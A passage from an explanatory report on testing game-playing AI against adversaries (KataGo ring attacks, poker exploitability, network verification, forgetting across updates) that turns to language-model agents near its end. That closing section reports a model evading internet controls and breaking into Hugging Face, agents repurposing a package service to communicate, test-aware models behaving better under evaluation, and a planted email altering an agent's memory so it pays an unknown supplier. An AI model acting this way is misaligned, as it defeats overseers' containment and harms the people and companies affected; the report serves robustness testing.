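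Tseng and colleagues suggest finding attacks more efficiently and getting programs to learn more from each one. They also suggest updating a program while people are attacking it. Each successful attack could then go into the next round of training, so the ease of repair would help the defender, though it wouldn't protect someone using a frozen copy.

### Training against many opponents

In self-play, a program mainly faces opponents that share its blind spots. Another approach is to train it against a varied population of opponents from the beginning. One such method, PSRO (policy-space response oracles), keeps every policy it has trained. It repeatedly calculates the mixture of these policies that is hardest for any of them to exploit, trains a new policy to beat that mixture, and adds the new policy to the collection.

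In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the collection starts with a policy that always plays rock. The best reply is paper, so PSRO adds it. Paper beats rock, so the best mixture of the two is to play paper every time. The best reply to that is scissors, which PSRO adds next. With all three in the collection, the best mixture is to play each a third of the time, which has an exploitability of zero. A program that trained only to beat its latest version would cycle from rock to paper to scissors forever.

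AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, trained in a league that included frozen copies of earlier players and exploiters trained to find weaknesses in the current ones. The main players trained against this whole group, so they had to keep beating old strategies while learning to handle new ones. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MAESTRO, a related method that chooses opponents and environments in pairs. In Go, this would mean choosing an opponent together with a starting position.

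Tseng and colleagues consider populations promising but did not train one from scratch. Their nine rounds are a partial test, because the defender's training data still included games against every earlier adversary. Even after training against nine opponents, the defender lost to a new one. But the nine were not very varied, because each had started from the one before and all of them attacked rings.

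The evidence from other games is not encouraging either. In the 2026 experiment that trained exploiters against three kinds of agent, league-trained agents did about as badly as the others. That was only one experiment in one game, and a larger or more varied league might do better. In Go, a league would also need the resources to train each exploiter, which was already a problem in the nine rounds. No one appears to have published a test of a league-trained Go program as strong as KataGo.

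### KataGo's networks since 2024

In May 2024, KataGo's developers released the first of a larger type of network, which they expected to be by far their strongest yet for a given number of visits. Tseng and colleagues attacked the older type because they would have had to update their attack software to run the new one. Their study therefore did not test the strongest KataGo networks against an adversary trained specifically to beat them.

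The developers have since moved to transformers. According to KataGo's training website, the first official release that supports them came out in July 2026, and the first transformer joined the main training run in August. By mid-November, the strongest network with a reliable rating was a transformer. In September, the developers had said the transformers were probably weaker than they should be because of training problems, which they were trying to fix.

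There appears to be no published attack on any KataGo network from 2025 or 2026, so nobody outside the project can say how vulnerable the current ones are. The website's ratings don't help, because they come from games between KataGo networks, and a network could gain hundreds of points without getting any better at defending rings.

The switch to transformers alone is no reason to expect that the weakness has gone, because the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained was also vulnerable to ring attacks. That transformer had never trained on ring positions, but KataGo's new networks may have, if their training data includes the games that Wu added.

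A tester could start by running the large-ring adversary against a current network. If the adversary lost, that would prove little, because earlier repairs stopped old adversaries but not new ones. The tester would then need to train the adversary further against the current network. The same step took 293 GPU-days in 2024, or about ten days on 30 V100 chips, and would take longer against a slower or more resistant network.

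## Can the worst case be calculated or proved instead of searched for?

Suppose a tester trains an adversary against a current KataGo network for ten days and the adversary still loses every game. The network may have no serious weakness, or the adversary may have needed more time or a better training method. A trained adversary gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because the best possible opponent does at least as well and may do far better.

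Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, ran into this problem in chess. They trained their own copy of the self-play program AlphaZero and attacked checkpoints from different stages of its training. Their adversary learned to beat the checkpoint from 50,000 training steps, but not those from 100,000 steps or later. Existing opponents could easily beat those later checkpoints, though, since even with search the trained program lost to the chess program Stockfish at any level above 5. Timbers and colleagues think the adversary failed because it never won a game early on and so had nothing to learn from.

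### Working backward through a small game

A tester has to consider every possible opponent to be certain of the worst case. This is easy in a small game, because the tester knows the frozen policy's probabilities and can work backward from the end of the game.

In one simple card game, each player puts in one chip. The frozen player gets an ace or a queen with equal chance, and the opponent always has a king. The frozen player can check, which ends the hand and gives the chips to the higher card, or bet a second chip. After a bet, the opponent can fold and lose one chip, or call by adding a second chip and comparing cards. The frozen player always bets with an ace and bluffs with 60 percent of its queens. The table shows the opponent's winnings after a bet, over 100 deals.

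| Frozen player's card | Bets | Opponent always calls | Opponent always folds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ace | 50 | −100 | −50 |
| Queen | 30 | +60 | −30 |
| Total | 80 | −40 | −80 |

Calling is better. The frozen player checks its other 20 queens, which gives the opponent 20 chips, so the best response loses a net 20 chips over 100 deals, or 0.2 a deal. Under perfect play, the frozen player would bluff with only a third of its queens and the opponent would lose 0.333 a deal. The frozen player's exploitability is the difference, about 0.133 chips a deal.

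The opponent has to treat aces and queens alike because it can't see the card. If the tester let the opponent fold against aces and call against queens, it would appear to win 30 chips. The calculation therefore has to track how likely each hidden card is, given how the frozen player has acted.

In a longer game, the tester solves the last decisions first and uses their values to solve the earlier ones. This takes one pass through the game, however many possible opponents there are.

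### Exact answers in limit poker

Heads-up limit Texas hold'em is a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. It has about 9 × 10¹⁷ game states, so a single pass at three billion states a second would take ten years. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, cut this to about a day on 72 processors, with four changes:

1. They walked through the publicly visible events (bets and shared cards) and handled all of a player's possible hands together, up to 1,326 at a time. This saved looking up the same probabilities repeatedly, and they estimate that it made the calculation 110 times faster.
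2. They sorted the hands by strength at the end of each deal instead of comparing every pair, which made that step 7.7 times faster.
3. They treated deals that differ only by swapping suits as the same deal, which made the tree 21.5 times smaller.
4. They split the work into 24,570 parts that could run separately.

They then calculated the exploitability of programs from a 2010 poker competition. The figures below are in thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand.

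| Program | Result against the top-ranked program | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Rockhopper (top-ranked) | – | 300 |
| Hyperborean | −3 | 135 |
| GGValuta | −7 | 237 |
| PULPO | −9 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 | 422 |
| Folding every hand | not tested | 750 |

Rockhopper, Hyperborean and PULPO played almost equally well, but PULPO was three times as exploitable as Hyperborean. A strong human professional aims to win about 50 on this scale, so even Hyperborean was far from safe against an opponent who knew its whole strategy.

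The calculation also exposed a problem with how developers were training these programs. Limit hold'em was too large to solve directly, so they solved a simplified version that treated similar hands as the same. Johanson and colleagues found that, beyond a certain point, further training kept reducing exploitability in the simplified game but slowly increased it in the real one. Without the exact calculation, the developers would have seen only the reduction in the simplified game.

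Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015) then computed a nearly perfect strategy for the full game in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*. Their program played against itself and, at every decision, kept a running total of how much better each action would have done. It chose actions in proportion to these totals. Unlike KataGo, the program covered every decision in the game in each round of self-play and stored its strategy in a table instead of a neural network. The computation used about 900 processor-years and 11 terabytes of storage.

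The final strategy's exploitability was 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Someone who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would play about 61 million hands. Luck would typically shift their average result by 0.64 thousandths, so even the best possible opponent would have more than a 1-in-20 chance of being behind after all those hands. Bowling and colleagues therefore call the game "essentially" solved.

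### A cheap lower bound for no-limit poker

In no-limit poker, players choose how much to bet, and the competition version has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. Nobody can walk through all of them. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, instead built a simple opponent that looks one action ahead. It works out how likely the frozen program is to hold each hand, given the program's bets so far, and then assumes that nobody will bet again after its own next action. When there is no bet to match, the expected gain from betting *a* chips is

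gain = *F* × pot + (1 − *F*) × (*W* × (pot + *a*) − (1 − *W*) × *a*)

where *F* is the chance that the program folds and *W* is the opponent's chance of winning if it doesn't. Suppose the pot is 10 chips, the bet is 10, the program folds half the time, and the opponent beats 35 percent of the hands that stay in. The gain is 5 + 0.5 × (7 − 6.5), or 5.25 chips. If the opponent would win 45 percent of the time by checking, that is worth only 4.5, so it bets.

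This opponent plays legal poker, so over enough hands it can't win more than the best response would. Lisý and Bowling tested four competition programs, including those that finished second and third in 2016, and found that each was exploitable for more than 3,180 thousandths of a big blind per hand. A program that folded every hand would have lost 750. The top three programs in the 2016 competition were separated by fewer than 24. The opponent did nearly as well when it used only bet sizes the programs had prepared for, so most of the losses came from treating different hands as the same.

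The size of the bound depended heavily on when the opponent could use its 56 actions. Against one program, it won 619 when it could use them throughout the hand and 5,062 when it could use them only in the last two betting rounds. Having more options early made it do worse because it bet too soon, before it had much information about the program's cards.

In another test, the opponent lost 536 a hand to a program that distinguished every possible hand but knew only a few bet sizes. A tester who stopped there would have found no weakness, but an exact calculation limited to those same bet sizes showed that the best response would win 90 a hand. When Lisý and Bowling let their opponent use other bet sizes late in the hand, it won 2,403 a hand.

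### Checking a learned best response

Lisý and Bowling's method relies on a rule of thumb about poker, so it doesn't carry over to Go. Timbers and colleagues replaced that rule with a neural network and a tree search, both trained against the frozen player. Their method is close to the one Wang and colleagues used on KataGo, but Timbers and colleagues also tested it in games small enough that the true worst case is known.

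In Liar's Dice and Leduc poker, which has six cards, the learned opponent achieved between 86 and 97 percent of the exact best response's gain against a random player and a trained but weak one. In Leduc poker, the learned opponent took 150 seconds, while an exact best response takes 30 millionths of a second to calculate.

They also compared it with Lisý and Bowling's simpler method in a larger poker game, against simple strategies whose exploitability they could calculate by hand. Against a random player, the learned opponent found 99 percent of the possible gain and the simpler method found 65 percent. Against a player who always calls, the learned opponent found 69 percent and the simpler method found 99 percent, because its assumption about future betting was exactly right. Both methods give lower bounds on exploitability, so a tester can run both and keep the higher result.

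This check can't be done in full-sized Go. The learned opponent reached 86 percent or better in tiny games, which is encouraging, but the same method achieved nothing against the later chess checkpoints, even though Stockfish could beat them.

In the 2022 version of the study, the DeepMind attack beat AlphaZero at Go in 90 percent of games without search and 65 percent at 800 visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that AlphaZero at 800 visits played at least as well as a top-200 professional.

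In the 2020 version, the adversary kept playing until the board was almost full, and when both sides then passed, the automatic scoring gave it the game. AlphaZero's search hardly examined passing until the end, when its network rated the move as a certain win. More search could correct this estimate, in one case lowering it to 0.23, but passing had already collected so many visits that AlphaZero passed anyway. Human players would have removed the dead stones and given AlphaZero the win. This weakness resembles KataGo's passing error much more than its trouble with rings.

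### What a proof about a network looks like

Testers would learn little even from an exact calculation of KataGo's exploitability. As Timbers and colleagues point out, a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns. Testers would learn more from proving a narrower claim, for example that KataGo never ignores a certain kind of threat.

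In formal verification, the tester chooses a range of inputs and a forbidden output, and a program called a verifier tries to prove that no input in the range produces that output. The verifier returns a proof or a counterexample, or no answer if it runs out of time.

Many networks are built from ReLU nodes, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into 0. Consider a network with one input *x* and two such nodes:

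output = max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*)

Suppose we want to prove that the output never exceeds 1 when *x* is between −1 and 1. Each of the two nodes is either on or off, which makes four cases. If only the first is on, the output is *x*, which is at most 1. If only the second is on, the output is −*x*, which is also at most 1. If both are on or both are off, *x* must be 0, so the output is 0 too. Checking these four cases proves the claim for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range, which sampling cannot do.

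Each node can be on or off, so *n* nodes can produce 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 nodes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) shows that the problem is NP-complete, so every known exact method can take exponentially long on the hardest examples. Its method avoids many of the cases by leaving a node undecided until its state matters. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10 percent of the nodes into on and off settled the rest automatically.

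They applied it to 45 small networks that advise drones on avoiding other aircraft. Each has 300 ReLU nodes and takes five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and both speeds. They proved, in under eight hours altogether, that 42 of the networks never output "clear of conflict" in a defined set of situations with another aircraft directly ahead. Proving another property took four and a half days for 41 networks, and the verifier ran out of time on four more. On one network, it found a real inconsistency with the table the network was meant to replace.

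A proof is useful only if the claim it proves is the right one. One claim the researchers checked was false for 35 networks, and they then decided that the behavior was acceptable. They also used rounded arithmetic for speed, so their proofs are not fully guaranteed to be correct.

### Verification in 2025 and 2026

Newer verifiers start with rough bounds instead of cases. In the two-node example, each node's output lies between 0 and 1, so the sum is at most 2, which is too loose a bound to prove the claim. The verifier then splits the input range at 0. On each half, one of the nodes is always 0, so the bound drops to 1 and the proof is complete. In a large network, the verifier may have to split many times, so its worst-case running time is still exponential.

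Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) that the best verifiers now work this way on graphics chips. The largest network in the competition had 138 million weights, probably about three times as many as the KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked. But the claims about it covered only changes to the pixels of particular images, from a single pixel to all of them. When the changes are small, most nodes stay either on or off throughout, so the verifier has much less to split. A set of claims about *every* state of a control system involved much smaller networks, with 1,000 to 4,000 weights and at most six input dimensions.

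Verifiers can be wrong too. The organizers counted five answers from the second-placed tool that were incorrect or lacked a required counterexample. They also found counterexamples that worked on one computer and failed on another because of rounding.

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) finds that most mature tools check one decision at a time. A policy that acts over many steps can pass that check at every step and still fail because small errors accumulate. Checking whole sequences requires a model of how the environment responds, and the number of possible situations grows rapidly with each step. The survey's comparison uses small tasks such as balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft. An opponent trying to make the policy fail makes the problem even harder, and the survey leaves that case open.

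Some tools map the whole region where a policy fails, which would help a tester more than a single counterexample. For one aircraft network, computing an exact map took 6,352 seconds. An approximate method covered about 90 percent of the region in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06 percent. On a spacecraft task, the approximate methods covered only about three quarters of the region.

Researchers are also extending the tools to other kinds of network. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts Katz and colleagues' approach to convolutional networks, the type KataGo used for years. Transformers, which KataGo has since adopted, are harder because their arithmetic doesn't divide neatly into on and off cases. The designers of one set of problems in the 2025 competition kept their two image-recognition transformers small, at under 80,000 weights each. Other problems involved larger networks with transformer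 parts, but only four or five input numbers could vary.

### Copying the policy into a decision tree

Another option is to replace the network with a decision tree, which is easier to check. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the ball is to the left of the paddle, that ends in an action. Each path through the tree covers a simple block of situations, so a verifier can check the paths one by one.

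*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) introduced a method called VIPER for copying a network into such a tree, with a toy version of the video game Pong among its examples. *MAVIPER* (2022), which extends it to several agents, describes the steps:

1. The current tree plays, and the method records the situations it reaches.
2. The network supplies the action it would have taken in each one.
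3. The method adds these examples to its collection and trains a new tree, giving more weight to situations where a wrong action would be costly.
4. After many rounds, it keeps the tree that plays best.

Letting the tree play matters because its mistakes lead to situations the network would never have reached. The weighting focuses a small tree's few questions on the situations where the choice of action makes the most difference. If the best action in a situation is worth 10 points and the worst 9.9, the example gets a weight of 0.1. If the worst is worth 0, the weight is 10.

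A proof about the tree does not apply to the network, so developers who want the guarantee have to use the tree instead. This is reasonable for simple control tasks if the tree performs well enough. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that VIPER's trees can grow so many branches that people can't follow them, even though a computer can still check them.

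For Go, a decision tree would be either too large to be practical or much weaker than KataGo. A tree that tests one point of the board at a time needs separate branches for each place the same ring of stones could appear. Tests on whole groups would make the tree smaller, but someone would have to write them, and they could have the same blind spots.

### What can anyone guarantee about KataGo?

No published method comes close to proving that KataGo is safe against every opponent, and the attacks have already shown that the versions tested were not. These tools also can't prove a claim about rings alone. The network that Wang and colleagues attacked has 256 channels at each of 361 board points. If each of its 40 blocks contains two layers of ReLU nodes, it has about 7.4 million nodes, roughly 25,000 times as many as one of the aircraft networks. At 4,096 visits, a proof about a single move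 would have to cover thousands of runs of the network, each of which affects where the search goes next. The proof would also need an exact definition of when a ring is in danger and which moves save it.

The proofs about small input changes that work for large image networks don't help much either, because a point on a Go board is empty, black or white and can't change slightly the way a pixel's brightness can.

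Because each point on the board has only these three states, though, a tester can check some small families of positions completely. If a position has 200 empty points, there are at most 79,600 ways to add two stones of either color. Running the bare network on all of them takes 80 seconds at 1,000 positions a second, and the result is a guarantee for that family on that computer. Checking every way to add ten stones would take about 700 million years at the same speed.

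Testers can also guarantee some behavior by adding ordinary code around the network. For example, the passing rule that Wang and colleagues wrote holds whatever the network recommends and whoever the opponent is, and nobody has to analyze the weights to prove it. But the guarantee covers only passing, and the rule can make KataGo lose a game, as it did in the seki position.

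## Does a test result survive further training?

KataGo's passing rule is ordinary code, so it keeps working when the developers switch to a newly trained network. Results about the network itself apply only to the weights the tester froze. In late 2023 KataGo's developers released new weights about every three days, judging by the networks that Tseng and colleagues list. Training an adversary takes much longer, so by the time a tester finishes with one network, several newer ones are usually available.

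### How much one update can change

*The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) measured how often a single training update changes an agent's preferred action. The agents play Atari video games by estimating the value of each action and taking the one with the highest estimate. After one update, the preferred action changed in about 9 percent of situations for one type of agent and 6 percent for another. The researchers asked more than 50 specialists how many updates it would take to change the preferred action in 10 percent of situations, and the median guess was 1,000.

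Late in training, when scores had stopped improving, each update could still change the preferred action in about 5 percent of situations. A training method that widens the gaps between action values reduced these changes, so many of them were probably between actions of nearly equal value. KataGo learns by copying the results of a search, so these percentages don't apply to it. But the results suggest that a steady rating is poor evidence that a program still makes the same decision in a particular position.

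Developers can sometimes change a network without changing its play at all. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe how they trained OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Over ten months they altered its network, its inputs or the game around it more than twenty times. Where they could, they built the new network so that

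π_new(*o*) = π_old(*o*) for every observation *o*

While training is frozen, an old test result still applies in full unless the game itself has changed. Eight days before OpenAI Five played the world champions, the team moved it to a new version of Dota 2, where the same actions could have different results.

### Attacks on earlier and later KataGo networks

Wang and colleagues tested saved copies of their cyclic adversary against three KataGo networks playing without search: an early one, one from about a quarter of the way through training, and the latest. The finished adversary beat the latest network and the middle one but did poorly against the early one. Copies from early in the adversary's training beat the early network but mostly lost to the two later ones.

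The early network may not have understood the danger any better than the others. Pelrine noticed in the sample games that the early network often defends when it is far ahead, capturing stones it does not need to capture, as human beginners do. Some of those captures happen to save the group under attack. If Pelrine is right, KataGo became more vulnerable as it learned to stop wasting moves, even though its average play improved.

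The gift attack, in which KataGo offers two stones it can't recapture, also failed against networks that probably had the weakness. Tseng and colleagues found that their adversary did badly against networks older than the one it had trained against. Wu's check showed that those older networks misjudge the same positions, so the adversary apparently couldn't lead them into those positions. A tester should therefore load the losing positions directly, as well as replaying the adversary from an empty board.

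Ring attacks carried over better between neighboring versions. The adversary that Tseng and colleagues trained against a series of KataGo releases beat every network of that type from March 2023 until early 2024, when the developers added the adversary's positions to the training data. KataGo was training on other ring positions throughout that period, which covers about 4.5 billion training steps. According to *Human games*, Pelrine's manual version of the attack also worked against a newer network that Wu had trained for a tournament.

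A weakness found in one version is therefore a good reason to suspect the same weakness in the next, at least until the developers train against it. A pass is much weaker evidence that the next version will also pass, because the adversary may have failed due to a habit, like the early network's needless captures, that the next update removes.

Testers should keep old adversaries and losing positions and run them against each new version, which takes little computing. If an old adversary can win 5 percent of its games against the new network, 60 games will include at least one win about 95 percent of the time, so testing ten old adversaries takes 600 games. Training a new adversary takes far more computing, so testers can run the old attacks on every release but train new adversaries only for some.

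### Can a removed weakness come back?

Training maintains a defense only while the training games include positions that require it. KataGo trains on a sliding window of recent data. By the time of the 2022 network that Wang's team attacked, self-play had produced 2.9 billion rows of training data, and the window held the latest 68 million, or about 2 percent. If the developers stopped generating games from ring positions, the existing games would eventually leave the window. Later updates could then weaken the defense, and the training data would no longer correct the problem.

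There appears to be no published case of KataGo losing a learned defense through further training. In Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds of attack and defense, each defender could still beat all the earlier adversaries, but the training window was large enough to keep every game from the earlier rounds. They had not planned this and think it probably helped, so their result doesn't show whether the defenses would last without those games.

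The clearest example of forgetting in Go comes from an adversary. When Wang and colleagues retrained the cyclic adversary to beat the May 2023 network, its win rate against the 2022 network fell from 97.3 percent to 55.8 percent. A defender could lose a skill in the same way. Forgetting isn't inevitable, though, since the adversaries in the nine rounds could generally still beat the earlier defenders, even after their old games had left the window.

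OpenAI had a related problem in August 2017 with an earlier bot that played Dota 2 one against one. *More on Dota 2* (OpenAI, 2017) describes how the team tested a newly trained version three hours before a match and found that it lost a lot of health in the opening, though the rest of its play was excellent. It had learned to bait other bots into attacking it. The fault was new, and the older version, from Monday, played the opening better, so the team used that version for the opening and the new one for the rest of the game. They finished this work 20 minutes before the opponent arrived. More self-play then fixed the opening.

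Outside games, *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) reports a failure closer to a returning weakness. The researchers trained wind-farm controllers in repeated rounds against adversaries that falsify sensor readings. The controller from one late round had effectively lost the ability to run the farm when no readings were falsified. With two of the three training methods, later adversaries also did less damage to a fixed expert controller than those from the first round. Because the newest adversary is not always the most dangerous, testers should keep the adversaries from every round.

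Developers can reduce forgetting by including old opponents in training. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls self-play notorious for forgetting how to beat past versions. OpenAI Five played 20 percent of its training games against its past versions for this reason. Prioritized fictitious self-play, which *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes, concentrates on the opponents that still cause trouble. In one form, it picks each old opponent with a probability proportional to

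(1 − *x*)^*p*

where *x* is the chance that the current agent beats that opponent, and a larger *p* puts more weight on the hardest ones. Suppose the agent beats three old opponents 90, 80 and 50 percent of the time and *p* is 1. They then get 12.5, 25 and 62.5 percent of the games. An opponent that the agent always beats gets none. If the agent later forgets how to beat it, the training won't reveal this unless someone measures *x* again.

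Some apparent forgetting comes from the software around the model. *SEAGym* (2026) tests language-model agents that modify their own tools and instructions, replaying the same 80 tasks with saved snapshots of each agent. One agent's score was higher at the end than at the start but collapsed at a snapshot in between, mainly because an update broke the required order of messages. Even after the agent fixed the error, it still failed one task it had previously solved, a loss that the higher final score would have hidden.

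### Freezing also helps attackers

A frozen system never learns from its losses, so it gives an attacker the same advantage it gives a tester. In April 2019 OpenAI let the public play OpenAI Five online for four days to find out how far people could exploit the program or reliably beat it (OpenAI, 2019).

According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, the program's learning was turned off, so every team played the same version and could repeat whatever had worked against it. WIN.gg is a small gaming site, and the detail does not come from OpenAI. Berner and colleagues report that the training run ended on April 22, the day after the matches, so OpenAI may have kept training a separate copy.

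Berner and colleagues report that 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games against OpenAI Five, which won 99.4 percent of them. Those wins include 3,140 games that the human team abandoned. If these are excluded, the program lost 42 of 4,117 games, about 1 percent. People often quit because they were losing, so the official loss rate of 0.6 percent may be more accurate.

Twenty-nine teams shared the 42 wins, and one of them won ten, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). The other 28 teams therefore shared 32 wins, so at most four of them won more than once. Engadget also reports that three other teams won three games in a row. Unless the two counts define a team differently, that conflicts with the official totals, because those three teams and the team with ten wins would have 19 wins, leaving only 23 for the other 25 winning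 teams.

ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* attributes the ten consecutive wins to a consistent strategy of split-pushing, which means attacking in several places at once to stretch the defense. A team with an even chance in each game would win ten in a row only about once in 1,000 attempts. General skill is also an unlikely explanation, because OpenAI Five had just beaten the world champions 2–0. The winning team had probably found a weakness that the program's overall record doesn't show.

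GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* quotes Greg Brockman of OpenAI as saying that nobody found the kind of easy exploit in OpenAI Five that works on hand-written bots. The program won its first 458 games or so and stayed unbeaten for six hours, which supports him. But the teams averaged only 2.3 games each, whereas the cyclic adversary played about a million games against KataGo. Nobody has reported training an adversary against OpenAI Five.

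### Updating a system while people attack it

Tseng and colleagues propose updating a program while attackers are still learning to beat it. An attacker who has spent weeks preparing might then face a program that has already trained on the attack. The nine rounds in Go favor this approach, because repairs took far fewer resources than attacks.

OpenAI's one-against-one bot is a small example of quick updates. It lost a game on a Monday to a professional who bought an unusual item early, and the team added that choice to its training. On Thursday Sumail, a top one-against-one player, lost 6–0 to the latest version but beat the previous day's version 2–1. If the two versions had been equally strong, the chance of both his wins coming in the three games against the older one would have been about 8 percent. OpenAI lists those three games second, so practice may also have helped Sumail.

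An update protects against an attack only if it changes the behavior that the attack exploits. The adversary that kept switching to KataGo's newest release trained against 17 networks over about four months. It still won most of its games against the December 2023 network. KataGo's developers weren't training against that adversary at the time, so the result is stronger evidence against relying on routine updates than against the proposal itself.

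Continuous updating also makes testing much harder. If the weights change after every game, the next opponent faces a version that nobody has tested. OpenAI's team caught the bot's bad opening because people checked the new version before using it. Automatic updating would have put that version straight into the match. An attacker who knows that a program learns from its games could also deliberately lose in ways that reward a bad habit, then exploit the habit later.

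Developers can compromise by updating on a schedule and testing each version before release. This limits how long an attacker can practice against any one version. If an attacker needs ten days to train an adversary and each version stays in use for 30 days, the attacker has 20 days to use it. If the weakness survives the update, the attacker may need little or no further training, so the schedule helps only if the developers keep finding and repairing weaknesses.

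Limiting how often people can play or query the program also slows attackers down. At 1,000 games a day, the million games that the cyclic adversary needed would take almost three years. The limit wouldn't have stopped Pelrine, who learned the attack from game records, and it wouldn't stop someone who trains an adversary against a similar open program. Neither compromise works once people can download the weights, as they can with KataGo, because they can keep the old version and practice against it for as long as they like.

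### A release procedure

Suppose developers plan to release a Go network, A, that will search with 4,096 visits a move.

1. **Freeze.** They save A's weights and record the engine version, rules and search settings. This establishes which player the results will describe, but nothing about how well it plays.

2. **Test.** They run their stored positions and old adversaries, then train a new adversary against A. It wins 120 of 200 games, or 60 percent, with a sampling error of about 7 percentage points. This establishes that an opponent can exploit A in normal play. They save the adversary and the positions where A made its losing moves.

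3. **Repair.** They train the network on most of those positions and keep the positions from earlier repairs in the data. They hold back the rest, including every ring in one area of the board. Better play on the training positions establishes only that the network can learn those examples.

4. **Freeze again.** They save the repaired network as B. The results for A now tell them what to check in B, but they are no longer measurements of the network to be released. The developers should choose B before the final tests. If they gave ten candidates 60 games each and every candidate still lost 5 percent of the time, there would be a 38 percent chance that at least one came through unbeaten.

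5. **Retest.** Four tests establish different things about B:
   - B plays 300 games against the adversary that beat A and wins them all. By the rule of three, that adversary's true win rate is probably below 1 percent at this number of visits.
   - B plays from the held-back positions. If it chooses correctly in 98 percent of the training positions but only 60 percent of these, it has learned the examples much better than the general defense. Any held-back positions that the developers use for another repair need replacing.
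   - B plays A and a fixed set of older networks, which shows whether the repair has weakened its ordinary play. OpenAI rated OpenAI Five against fixed opponents in this way throughout its training.
   - The developers train the old adversary further against B, and another from a much earlier checkpoint, with a computing budget they set in advance. If either succeeds, they return to step 3. If both fail, B has withstood those two attacks at that budget, and a larger or different attack might still work.

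The developers then release B with the settings they tested. If they train it for even one more day, they return to step 1 with the new network and add B's adversaries and positions to the stored tests.

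## Do the lessons from games apply to general-purpose AI agents?

Developers of language-model agents also test, repair and release one version after another. In such an agent, a language model (a network trained to predict text) repeatedly chooses an action, such as searching the web, editing a file or sending an email, and then reads the result. Ordinary software called tools carries out the actions, and many agents have a memory of notes saved for later tasks. These agents lack much of what made KataGo easy to test.

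### What Go gives a tester

Go's rules never change, and they determine exactly which position follows each move. A general-purpose agent deals with websites, other companies' software and people, all of which can change between tests. A tester can simulate them, but the results are only as reliable as the simulation is accurate.

A Go player has at most 362 choices on a turn, counting the pass. An agent acts by writing text, and if it chooses from 100,000 tokens, a command ten tokens long has 10⁵⁰ possible forms. It can also find actions its developers didn't know were available. Testing an agent can therefore do harm, while the Go program KataGo can't hurt anyone by losing a test game. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, an OpenAI model got around the controls that kept it off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 日本時事新聞's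 *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that the agents had turned an internal service for software packages into a message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart.

A game of Go also has a clear winner, while an agent's testers have to define failure themselves and often need another model to judge it. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained a model to attack its other models. Some of the attacks worked only because of how they were graded. In one, the defending model had instructions to avoid symbols and pictograms, and the attacker asked it to reply in Chinese. The grading code treated a Chinese reply as a violation, so the attacker won. Critics of the pass attack on KataGo similarly complained that it worked only because of the automatic scoring.

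Testers can run repeated trials on general-purpose agents, but each trial takes more time and computing power than a game. The cyclic adversary played about a million games against KataGo. A million agent tasks lasting two hours each would take about eight days with 10,000 copies running at once. A large developer could manage that, since OpenAI has run 10,000 agents on a single mathematics problem, but few outsiders could. Testers also have to run the trials in a simulation if the actions are hard to undo, such as sending an email.

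Anyone can download KataGo and check a published result, but OpenAI's most capable models are private, and outsiders test them on OpenAI's terms. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four groups that will work in a secure environment on the company's premises, under rules about what they may publish and when. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot program looks much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

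A language model may also be able to detect that it is being tested, a problem that OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) calls eval-awareness. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the results will overstate how well it behaves the rest of the time. KataGo's network can't detect a test because it receives the same kind of input in a test game as in any other game.

### Frozen weights and changing behavior

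Freezing KataGo's weights, engine and settings fixes how it plays, apart from chance. Freezing an agent's weights fixes much less. For KataGo's bare network, the move *a* depends on the position *s*, which includes the rules and recent moves:

*a* = π(*s*)

For an agent, the next action depends on at least three things:

*a* = π(*p*, *h*, *m*)

Here *p* is the prompt (the instructions from the developer and user), *h* is everything that has happened in the task so far, including what the tools returned, and *m* is the stored notes. The weights fix π, but *p*, *h* and *m* can still change.

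Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices. On Monday, a tester asks it to pay an unknown supplier, and it refuses. On Tuesday, someone emails the agent claiming that the finance department has approved the supplier, and the agent saves this in its notes. On Wednesday, the tester repeats the request and the agent pays. Monday's result is now out of date, even though the agent's weights haven't changed.

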